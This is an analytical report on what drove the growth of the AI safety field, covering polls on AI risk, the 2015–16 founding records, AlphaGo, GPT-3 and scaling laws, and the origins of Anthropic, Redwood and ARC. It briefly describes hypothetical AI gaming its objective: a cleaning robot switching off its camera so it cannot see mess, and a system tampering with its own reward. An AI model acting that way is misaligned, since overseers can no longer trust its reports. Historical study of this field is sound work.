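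Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters of 2023 and Britain's AI summit that November. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI chatbots. If that month set the top of the scale, rises in 2023 may be too small to see on it. Frightened people might also have searched for "is AI dangerous" or the name of a scientist in the news. The data show that the two phrases never became popular, but this doesn't mean that nobody was interested in the danger.

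The two periods can still be usefully compared. By this measure, people looked up AI regulation far more after reports of suicides than after the release of GPT-4 or the warnings from famous scientists. The suicides were incidents, not capability shocks. Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in this conclusion, because several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI, and they recommend talking to the public about everyday harms instead of extinction.

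### The open letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its letter on 22 March 2023. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

On 1 May, the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, so reporters could hardly dismiss him as an outsider who misunderstood the technology.

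On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

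The timing suggests that the signatories, more than any model, drew the coverage of extinction. By 30 May, GPT-4 had been out for eleven weeks, but the statement still made headlines around the world because the people building the technology had signed it. The open letter of 2015 had also drawn attention, long before most people had used a chatbot.

On the other hand, the models were a large part of why these people spoke up and why editors listened. The pause letter used GPT-4 as its threshold. Hinton told the *Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. The surge in articles about AI also gave warnings about it a large audience. Most likely, the models drew attention to AI and the signatories directed some of it towards extinction. To the extent that the models changed the signatories' minds, the attention to extinction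 was also an effect of the shock, though a delayed one.

Earlier funding had helped too. The Center for AI Safety was a grantee of Open Philanthropy, which cited the statement as evidence that its early commitment to AI safety had raised awareness of the risks. A funder has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Center did have staff and contacts before the public was paying attention. This roughly fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows.

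The warnings seem to have moved politicians and journalists more than the public. *Big bang, low bar* describes how the White House and Downing Street were discussing extinction risk within months, even though few people were searching for "AI extinction". It also describes the backlash. In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks, and a week later the *Washington Post* ran a sceptical article about elite universities' fixation on an AI apocalypse. A simple count of articles about AI risk would include this criticism as part of the growth in attention.

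### Experiments on what changes people's minds

Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect of alarming news in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about harms that AI already causes or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various things that AI might do.

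| Rating after headlines about existential risk, compared with the control group | Scale | Change | Holds after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm, first experiment | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI could cause existential harm, third experiment | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI could cause existential harm, third experiment | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms, second experiment | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
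| Impact of immediate harms, third experiment | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines raised concern about catastrophe only slightly. The two clearest results amount to 6–7% of the four-point range of the 1-to-5 scale. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms, such as job losses and misinformation, than existential ones.

*Nature*'s editors had worried that doomsday talk would distract people from present harms. The second experiment gave some support to that worry, but the effect disappeared in the larger third experiment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) likewise concludes that attention to immediate problems has not fallen and in some cases has grown alongside discussion of existential risk.

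Participants in 2024, including those in the control group, had already lived through more than a year of such headlines, so these small effects don't show that the news of 2023 did little. The experiments measured only the immediate effect of reading five more. They also compared only different kinds of news. Nobody in them tried a powerful new model for the first time, so they can't show whether using ChatGPT worries people more than reading about it does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk that March, notes that few studies have looked at whether people change their minds after hearing the case in full.

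Trippenbach and colleagues tested several themes on 1,063 people to see which messages might get people to act. They found that jobs and children had the most potential, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

Their result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a headline can make extinction seem slightly more plausible without making anyone want to join a campaign. It is also weak evidence about recruitment to the AI safety field. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that people already in the field are unusual, since early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

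### Concern is common but rarely decides votes

AI's salience, or its importance to people compared with other issues, is much lower than their level of concern would suggest. In December 2025, AP-NORC (2025), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked Americans to list up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in 2026. Immigration came first, with 44%. AI was not in the top ten, even though the tenth-place issue had only 13%.

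Europeans gave similar answers. A June 2025 survey used by Trippenbach and colleagues questioned about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

More people pick AI when they can choose many issues. In another AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults in October 2026, 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote in the midterm elections, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). AI was far behind the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%). The 35% isn't evidence of growth since the previous December, because the questions were so different.

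By comparison, support for rules on AI is very high. EconoTimes also reports a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 91% of Americans considered guardrails on AI important and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Yet in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional staff thought AI or data centres would be among voters' top three issues.

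Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that when the public ranks an issue low, policy depends mainly on elites and institutions. AI's low salience therefore gives a small group of AI safety specialists disproportionate influence, but it also gives more influence to AI companies, which can spend far more on lobbying. It also means that neither major US party has had to commit to a position on AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy.

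AI is becoming a local political issue mostly because of data centres. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, found that 61% of registered voters dislike officials who support building data centres in their area, and only 8% like them. In a Gallup poll cited by EconoTimes, 30% of voters called data centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. Concern about AI's effect on the environment also grew over the year to September, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). More capable models may lead companies to build more data centres, but neighbours can object to noise, water use and electricity bills without knowing what the models can do. If AI becomes a more important election issue for these reasons, the rise in polls will have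 little to do with any capability shock and may do nothing for AI safety.

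## Founding records of 2015 and 2016 and the role of AlphaGo

Polls can show when opinion changed, but not why someone founds a research centre or gives away $10 million. Several of the people who built up the AI safety field in 2015 and 2016 left emails, announcements and blog posts about their reasons. AlphaGo plays only a small part in these records, and much of the growth had begun before it beat Lee Sedol in March 2016.

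| Date | AI safety field | AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | | DeepMind describes a program that learns to play Atari video games |
| January 2014 | Open Philanthropy starts to investigate AI risk | Google buys DeepMind |
| July 2014 | Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | |
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference; Elon Musk gives $10 million | |
| February 2015 | | DeepMind publishes a stronger Atari player |
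| March 2015 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a priority cause | |
| October 2015 | | AlphaGo beats a professional in private |
| December 2015 | OpenAI and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre announce their launch | |
| January 2016 | | DeepMind publishes the AlphaGo result |
| March 2016 | | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a major priority for the year | |
| June 2016 | Researchers publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | |
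| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opens at Berkeley | |
| September 2016 | Technology companies announce the Partnership on AI | |

The Future of Life Institute brought leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico for its first conference. Musk attended and announced the $10 million gift within two weeks. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important."

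The institute used about $6 million of the gift for a grant competition, which drew nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million because there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover, and the two donors funded 37 projects. The winners were known by July 2015, three months before AlphaGo first beat a professional. DeepMind kept that victory secret until January 2016, so OpenAI and the Leverhulme Centre also started before the public knew of it. Some founders may have heard rumours, but their announcements and emails from 2015 don't mention Go.

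### Spending nearly doubled before AlphaGo

Farquhar also broke down the field's spending by year and type of work. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
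| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.26, without training |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

Spending grew by 87% in 2015 and by 100% in 2016. If AlphaGo had set off the growth, 2015 should have been much quieter.

Roughly a third of the growth in 2016, the year of AlphaGo, came from grants that a review panel had chosen in the summer of 2015. University research accounts for $1.22 million of the year's $3.28 million increase, and most of that was money from the Future of Life Institute's competition. Farquhar assumed that the winners spent none of their grant money in 2015 and 37% of it in 2016, because universities take months to process grants.

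Companies added another $0.9 million in 2016, enough for three researchers at Farquhar's estimate of $300,000 a year each. Most of DeepMind's new safety staff arrived at the end of the year, late enough for AlphaGo to have influenced them. But several researchers had moved to companies from nonprofits and universities, where they were already working on AI safety for less money, so spending on them rose more than the amount of research did.

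The estimates are rough in other ways. Farquhar relied on conversations to judge how much time company researchers spent on safety, left out mainstream computer science that might prove useful, and may have counted some money twice when one charity passed it to another. His forecast for 2017 is $9.09 million in the table but $10.5 million in the text. About $1 million of the difference is probably rationality training, which the charts include but the table leaves blank for that year. He also put growth in strategy budgets at about 20%, although his table shows them rising by 61% in 2016.

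Farquhar dates the field's growth from the publication of *Superintelligence*. His figures are consistent with that, but they begin in the year the book came out, so they can't show whether spending was already rising.

### Karnofsky's reasons

Open Philanthropy's choice of AI risk mattered more for later funding than any other decision of these years, and Holden Karnofsky explained it at length. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he says he had doubted MIRI's warnings since 2007. He assumed that qualified scientists would be worried if the danger were real, and he took their silence to mean they had good counterarguments. He had also argued in 2012 that advanced AI might work as a "tool" that gives people answers rather than an "agent" that pursues its own goals.

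Karnofsky's "most dramatic update" came from the reception of *Superintelligence*. He had skimmed the book before its release and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, because its message was so close to MIRI's. But public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky found none of the critics' objections convincing. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference then persuaded him that the experts had no unstated counterarguments.

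Progress in AI had a secondary role. Karnofsky learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, which weakened his main objection. During 2015 he also came to expect powerful AI much sooner.

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 6 May, about seven weeks after the Lee Sedol match, Karnofsky (2016) gave at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He based this forecast largely on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about which technical problems remained. Without the forecast, he wrote, AI risk would probably still have been one of the charity's causes, but with a lower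 priority.

Karnofsky gave four examples of recent progress: AlphaGo, image recognition, speech recognition and the spread of deep learning to new tasks, such as Atari games. He called it "debatable" whether AlphaGo's performance was surprising, given how much money and hardware had gone into it. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he then argued that the cause was important, neglected and open to useful work, without mentioning AlphaGo. He used the Atari-playing program to explain how a system might learn to tamper with its own reward.

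The match could have helped in ways that Karnofsky didn't record. Over the previous couple of months, the charity had spoken to 25 AI researchers and found fewer strong sceptics than it expected. AlphaGo was in the news for much of that time and may have made the researchers more receptive. The Puerto Rico letter, from a year earlier, could have had the same effect.

Publicity could also have discouraged Karnofsky from funding work on AI risk. In 2015, he wondered whether the book's success and Musk's gift meant that the field no longer needed his charity's money. A donor who looks for neglected problems may give less after a shock, because other donors have noticed them too.

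### OpenAI and the fear of Google

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, a collection of court exhibits and other published messages. Altman proposed a nonprofit modelled on the Manhattan Project, and a month later added that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

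The launch announcement by OpenAI (2015) gives recent progress more weight than these emails do. It describes how deep learning, which researchers had explored for decades, had begun to produce outstanding results in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. The founders argued that human-level AI was hard to predict, so the world needed a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

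Musk later gave a more personal explanation, reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). He testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page of Google called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk dated the quarrel to 2015, while his biographer Walter Isaacson dated it to 2013. When he testified, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, so he had a reason to stress how noble that mission had been. But according to both his account and Altman's email, the founders feared Google's lead in AI.

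AlphaGo may have added to that fear. On 22 February 2016, less than a month after DeepMind published its result, Musk wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and was "obviously making major progress". He told OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman to offer new recruits more money. But Musk didn't name AlphaGo, and OpenAI had already raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each in December 2015, after hearing that DeepMind planned to outbid it. If AlphaGo did influence Musk, the immediate result was more expensive competition for people who could build powerful AI.

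### What came after the match

AlphaGo can only have caused what came after it, and the best candidate is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published in June. Its opening sentence lists Go, computer vision, video games and self-driving vehicles as areas of rapid progress. The paper turns worries about AI into five research problems, which it illustrates with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might, for example, knock over a vase to finish sooner, or switch off its camera so that it can't see any mess. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the five problems as a commonly cited way of classifying the field's problems.

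Amodei and colleagues argued that such accidents were becoming more important because of reinforcement learning, more complex environments and systems that act with less supervision. AlphaGo used reinforcement learning, but so did the earlier Atari player. Two of the group were already involved in the subject in 2015. Amodei helped Open Philanthropy assess applications for that year's grants, and Paul Christiano led one of the winning projects. Amodei and colleagues also wrote that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking the extreme scenarios in *Superintelligence*.

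CHAI's origins also predate the AlphaGo match. Its founder, Russell, had publicly agreed with Bostrom's central worry in 2014 and won one of the 2015 grants. The new factor in 2016 was Open Philanthropy, which had decided to spend heavily on AI risk and could pay for the centre.

The Partnership on AI is harder to explain. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced it six months after the match, when AI had become a much more prominent public issue. AlphaGo probably contributed to that, but the companies also had to answer questions about privacy, bias and jobs, which have little to do with Go.

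### A book, a trend and a match

Of the possible causes, *Superintelligence* has the best support in the records. It came out before nearly every founding, and Karnofsky, the field's most important new donor, named its reception as the main reason he changed his mind. MIRI had been making similar arguments for years without much success, but Bostrom was an Oxford professor and, in Karnofsky's view, stated them more clearly and carefully. Deep learning had also made powerful AI seem less remote by 2014, so the same book might have had less effect ten years earlier.

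Progress in AI wasn't enough to make every book about its dangers succeed, though. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, which also warned about AI, appeared in October 2013, when deep learning was already advancing quickly. *Timeline of AI safety* lists both Barrat's book and Bostrom's but credits only Bostrom's with a "tremendous impact".

Deep learning is the only one of the three causes that Karnofsky, OpenAI's founders and "Concrete Problems" all cite as a reason. It also helps explain why people with such different plans acted within two years of one another. But it was a run of results over several years, so it resembles a trend more than a shock. The Atari player comes closest to a single event. DeepMind described it a month before Google bought the company, reportedly for $500 million, and Google's strength in AI was what worried OpenAI's founders. Although few people outside the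 field had heard of the Atari player, it may therefore have led indirectly to OpenAI.

AlphaGo, the most famous AI result of 2016, has the weakest claim of the three to have driven the growth of AI safety. It seems to have added little to that year's institutions. OpenAI, the Leverhulme Centre and the first academic grants would have existed without it, and CHAI probably would have too. Founders' records leave out students and junior researchers, however, and some of them may have chosen the field because of the match.

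### AlphaGo's effect in East Asia

Governments in East Asia responded more visibly, mostly by promoting AI. Two days after the Lee Sedol match ended, South Korea announced that it would spend 1 trillion won, or about $860 million, on AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have learned from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. The plan averaged $172 million a year, 26 times Farquhar's estimate of what the whole AI safety field spent in 2016. Officials could hardly have designed the plan in two days, so the match probably helped to launch one they had largely prepared, which fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows.

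In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in China. Two months later, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan called for safety rules and ethical standards, but its main aim was a stronger AI industry. Work on the plan had begun before the match, so AlphaGo may have added urgency without being the original cause. If the plan counts as part of AlphaGo's effect, the match probably reduced safety's share of AI spending.

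### The funding gap of 2018 and what survived

Farquhar warned in early 2017 that the field might face a "funding cliff" the following year. This was a reasonable fear, because the conditions of Musk's gift required the Future of Life Institute to spread the money evenly over three years. Grants to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were also due to end in 2018.

The field as a whole doesn't seem to have hit the funding cliff. *Timeline of AI safety* lists new Open Philanthropy grants in 2017 of $2 million to the Future of Humanity Institute, $2.4 million to a machine learning institute in Montreal and $3.75 million to MIRI. In December, Jaan Tallinn gave about $5 million to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports researchers and also made grants. These four gifts total about $13.15 million, twice the field's spending in 2016, even without Open Philanthropy's much larger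 grant to OpenAI.

Some of that money covered several years, and nobody seems to have repeated Farquhar's count for 2018, so individual academics may still have lost their funding. MIRI never matched its 2017 fundraiser, partly because cryptocurrency prices had been unusually high that year. But because of the decisions of 2015 and 2016, the field had a large regular donor by the time Musk's grants ran out.

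Most of the institutions lasted. The Future of Life Institute has more than 35 full-time staff, according to a note about the institute under Galef's *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (2015). CHAI and the Leverhulme Centre both appear in McAleese's September 2025 count, and the Partnership on AI was still active that year. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, closed in April 2024 after its university faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money.

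OpenAI survived in a very different form. After a 2025 restructuring, its nonprofit arm held 26% of a company recently valued at $852 billion, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. Musk sued over OpenAI's turn towards profit, and the jury sided with OpenAI.

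## Founders' accounts of GPT-3 and the safety organisations of 2020 to 2022

Several of the next founders came from OpenAI. Seven people left around the end of 2020 to start Anthropic, and Paul Christiano left at about the same time to start the Alignment Research Center (ARC). AI's growing abilities play a much larger part in the Anthropic founders' story than AlphaGo does in the records of 2015 and 2016. But the founders had helped to build GPT-3, so it can't have shocked them the way it shocked other specialists.

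### What specialists learned in 2020

Five months before GPT-3's release, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, described how language models improve as they grow. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. They scored each one by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. For models with enough data and training, the loss followed a simple formula:

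Loss = (*c* ÷ *N*)^0.076

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *c* is a constant. Doubling *N* multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, which cuts it by about 5%. Similar formulas held for the amount of data and computing power. The shape of the model had little effect on the loss. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends levelling off, but noted that they must eventually.

A 5% gain for twice the size is modest, and *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) stresses that each extra unit of data or parameters brings a smaller improvement. But the gain was predictable, so a company could use cheap models to estimate how well an expensive one would perform. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (early 2025), Amodei recalled measuring these trends when models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. His group forecast that the trends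 would continue at costs of up to $10 billion.

The formulas also implied that a company with ten times the computing power should make its model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to very large models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. According to the formula for model size, going from 1.5 billion to 175 billion parameters cuts the loss by about 30%.

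The formula did not predict what a model with 30% less loss could do. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Researchers had usually needed thousands of examples to retrain a model for each new task. Brown and colleagues instead typed a few examples, usually 10 to 100, into GPT-3's prompt and left the model unchanged. For arithmetic, they gave it some sums with answers, followed by one without an answer.

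| Task, with examples in the prompt | Model with 13 billion parameters | GPT-3, with 175 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about 50% correct | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80% |
| Three-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94% |
| Four-digit addition | under 10% | about 25% |

Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions they had tested it on and found only 17, so it had not simply memorised the answers. They also asked about 80 Americans to tell its short news articles from real ones. The participants were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 86% for articles from a deliberately bad model. GPT-3 still had obvious weaknesses. For example, it couldn't spell a word backwards, and it did poorly on some reading comprehension tests.

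The arithmetic results were particularly relevant to safety. Loss had fallen smoothly as models grew, but the ability to add three-digit numbers appeared quite suddenly between two model sizes. Amodei later compared this jump to the worry that AI might change very fast as it approaches human level. Specialists therefore had good reason to expect stronger models, but little idea which abilities they would have.

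### What the founders say

| Organisation | Started | Reasons given | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | July 2020 | To build an open equivalent of GPT-3 | Cites GPT-3 or scaling |
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | To combine scaling with safety; distrust of OpenAI's leaders | Cites GPT-3 or scaling |
| Redwood Research | Apparently 2019; expanded in 2021 | To give alignment researchers a focused place to work | Cites other reasons |
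| ARC | 2021 | To work on the theory of alignment | Unclear |
| Conjecture | 2022 | To expand alignment research | Unclear |

Anthropic's founders have talked most often about their reasons for starting their company. Their earliest account is the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), from about a year after the company started. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, said the group wanted to make a "focused research bet" with people who shared a view of AI. Dario Amodei described the bet as scaling plus safety, and wanted an organisation that could base all its decisions on that bet.

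In Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario Amodei linked his departure directly to GPT-2 and GPT-3. After building them, his group believed more strongly than most colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, but also that computing power alone wouldn't give a model good values. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic published, one says of GPT-3 and the scaling laws that "we could see it in front of us in 2020". The group feared that it would soon be too late to influence how companies developed AI.

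EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. OpenAI kept GPT-3's parameters private, and the volunteers wanted a similar model that anyone could study, including safety researchers outside the big companies. EleutherAI is the clearest case of a group forming in direct response to GPT-3's release, though many of the volunteers cared more about open research than about safety.

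In October 2021, when Redwood Research had ten staff, its leaders gave quite different reasons while answering questions online. They guessed that about 100 people worked on alignment out of concern for existential risk, and that another 30 to 100 would join them if the right institutions existed. They thought a laboratory devoted entirely to alignment would stay focused on the most important problems. They also doubted that weak models were holding the field back, since researchers had probably done less than half of the useful work possible with existing models.

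According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Redwood apparently began in 2019. If so, GPT-3, which was released in 2020, can't have caused its founding. But language models did influence what Redwood worked on. Its early project was to train one to continue stories without ever describing an injury.

The timing of ARC's founding is as consistent with the wider departures from OpenAI as with a response to GPT-3. ARC worked on theory, which doesn't need a huge model. Conjecture is indirectly connected to GPT-3 through EleutherAI, which two of Conjecture's three founders, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, had helped to start. GPT-3 helps to explain how they came to work together, but not why they started a company two years later.

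These five cases are not independent. Christiano and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy both sat on Redwood's board. Christiano had also worked with Anthropic's founders at OpenAI, and Karnofsky is married to one of them, Daniela Amodei. A single argument or quarrel among these people could have affected three of the five organisations.

### How far to trust the accounts

Founders know their own motives best, but they can't know what they would have done if GPT-3 had failed. Their accounts also have commercial value. In a *Wall Street Journal* article that To Vima republished in 2026, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin report that Anthropic's staff call its brand strategy the "healthy alternative" to rivals. Anthropic therefore benefits from a story in which its founders saw the danger early and left OpenAI on principle.

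The founders' account has also changed over time. In the 2022 podcast, the Amodeis explained their departure without criticising OpenAI's leaders. In 2025, Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the group had felt those leaders weren't taking safety seriously. He may have been more tactful in 2022, when Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet competing for customers. Documents from the time would be better evidence. Tech Brew reports that a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation drew on more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took at OpenAI.

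### Quarrels, money and people

Hagey and Jin describe years of conflict before GPT-3. Amodei was horrified when OpenAI dismissed 10–20% of its staff in 2017, and he considered resigning when co-founder Greg Brockman suggested selling advanced AI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Later disputes were about promotions, credit and who was invited to meet Barack Obama. In late 2020, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Amodei to ask him to stay. Amodei said that to stay he would have to report directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman.

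That conversation is the strongest evidence against the view that GPT-3's capabilities alone led to Anthropic's founding. If Altman had accepted those terms, Anthropic might not exist, even though GPT-3 would have been just as capable. Hagey and Jin relied on current and former employees of both companies, who have their own reasons to make the split look petty or noble. But the detail about reporting lines is specific, and neither side has an obvious reason to invent it.

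Language models were also one cause of the quarrels. Daniela Amodei, who helped lead OpenAI's language project, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join it. *Anthropic AI*, a page of notes on the company, quotes a press report that the split followed disagreements about OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. OpenAI needed the money because larger models cost more to train. The dispute inside OpenAI is therefore only partly a rival explanation, since success with scaling made the language project worth fighting over and attracted Microsoft's investment.

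Money explains the growth of these organisations better than their founding. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI before the cryptocurrency boom peaked, but the company raised $124 million in May 2021 and a much larger sum in 2022, in a round led by FTX's executives. Redwood also expanded while funding was plentiful. Without that money, both might have stayed small.

The supply of people for AI safety work had been growing since before GPT-3. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who both later co-founded Anthropic, had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016. Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, came from MIRI. One of Anthropic's founders recalled asking in 2016 how to help with AI safety and being told that it required great skill in decision theory, the formal study of choice. OpenAI then told him that an engineer could help. Large language models created far more work for engineers,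 so people who had been interested in safety for years became easier to employ.

Scaling seems to explain the form Anthropic took better than it explains why its founders left OpenAI. One co-founder argued for a long time that the group should start a nonprofit and work only on safety research. The others wanted to study models close to the best available, which were too expensive for most charities. Without the scaling laws, the unhappy group might still have left OpenAI but started something more like ARC.

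### Forecasts moved for a few people first

In September 2020, three months after GPT-3's release, Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated a 15% chance that AI would transform the world by 2036 and a 50% chance that it would do so by about 2050. In August 2022, Cotra raised the estimate for 2036 to 35% and moved the 50% date to about 2040, partly because larger models had kept improving without any major failure of the scaling trend. The first forecast already came after GPT-3, so the change mostly reflects what happened over the next two years.

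Most machine learning researchers changed their minds later. AI Impacts has asked them when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey and about 2060 in the summer of 2022, two years after GPT-3. In the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was 2047. Different people answered each time, but that alone would not easily explain a shift of one year followed by a shift of thirteen.

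These surveys also give some reason to doubt people's memories of GPT-3. Many of the language researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed in 2025 remembered it as the moment everything changed. They worked more closely with language models than most of AI Impacts' respondents did, which may explain the difference. But ChatGPT's later success may also have made GPT-3 seem more of a turning point than it did in 2020.

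### Why so many technical organisations followed a little-known model

A technical safety organisation can start without public interest, but it needs a few researchers, a donor who already takes the problem seriously, and something to work on. In 2020, the researchers and donors knew one another, and GPT-3 showed that language models were worth studying. In the 2022 podcast, Dario Amodei said that existing models had some of the properties that worried him about future ones, and that this might not have been true five years earlier.

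OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3 private may also have encouraged people to start new organisations, because outsiders who wanted to examine the model's inner workings had to build a similar one themselves, as EleutherAI did. Policy institutes need officials who want advice, and few officials had heard of GPT-3. This would explain why the number of new technical organisations rose in 2021 and 2022, while new policy organisations became more common only after ChatGPT.

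The explanation is plausible but rests on a few famous cases. About two dozen technical organisations started in those two years, and most of their founders left no detailed account. Some may have started because FTX was offering money or because a founder's friend had just started one. The accounts that exist fit a gradual response by people who had followed the trend since 2019 better than a sudden reaction to GPT-3's release in June 2020.

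### What became of the five

After Redwood's researchers finished their first paper on AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm even if the systems try to cause it, Shlegeris and others seriously considered shutting Redwood down and joining AI companies. Shlegeris is now its chief executive, and Redwood is among the largest recipients of Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants.

ARC stayed small but had considerable influence through METR, the testing organisation that grew out of it. Christiano moved to the American government's AI safety institute in 2024. EleutherAI became a formal nonprofit in 2023 and has since worked with the British equivalent of that institute to make open models harder to misuse. Conjecture turned partly to commercial products, while Leahy became a prominent campaigner for limits on AI development.

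Anthropic changed the most. By early 2026 it was worth more than $300 billion, according to Hagey and Jin, and was preparing to go public. It was also responsible for two of the nine capability shocks listed at the start, Claude Mythos Preview and the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Did Anthropic make AI safer or faster?

In *Building Anthropic*, one of the company's founders recalls being reluctant to leave OpenAI because he didn't know whether more AI laboratories would be good for the world. This is the main objection to founding Anthropic. Another strong competitor gives every company a reason to move faster and attracts investment that pays for larger models.

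Anthropic's position on how far to push model capabilities has changed. In 2022, Dario Amodei said the company needed models reasonably close to the best available, but shouldn't race ahead or try to build much bigger ones than its rivals. Anthropic followed that policy at first. He says it held back the first version of Claude for about six months in 2022, partly because it was unsure how safe the model was and partly to avoid starting a race. The release of ChatGPT then started one. The delay may have postponed the public shock by a few months, but Anthropic has since become one of the companies leading the race.

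Anthropic replies that it can start a "race to the top". If it shows that a safe model can also sell well, customers, regulators and job applicants will expect safe models from its rivals too. A laboratory that refused to build powerful models couldn't demonstrate this, and other companies would build them regardless. Amodei's main example is the responsible scaling policy, which commits a company to test its models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards as those abilities grow. Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and he says the other companies followed within months.

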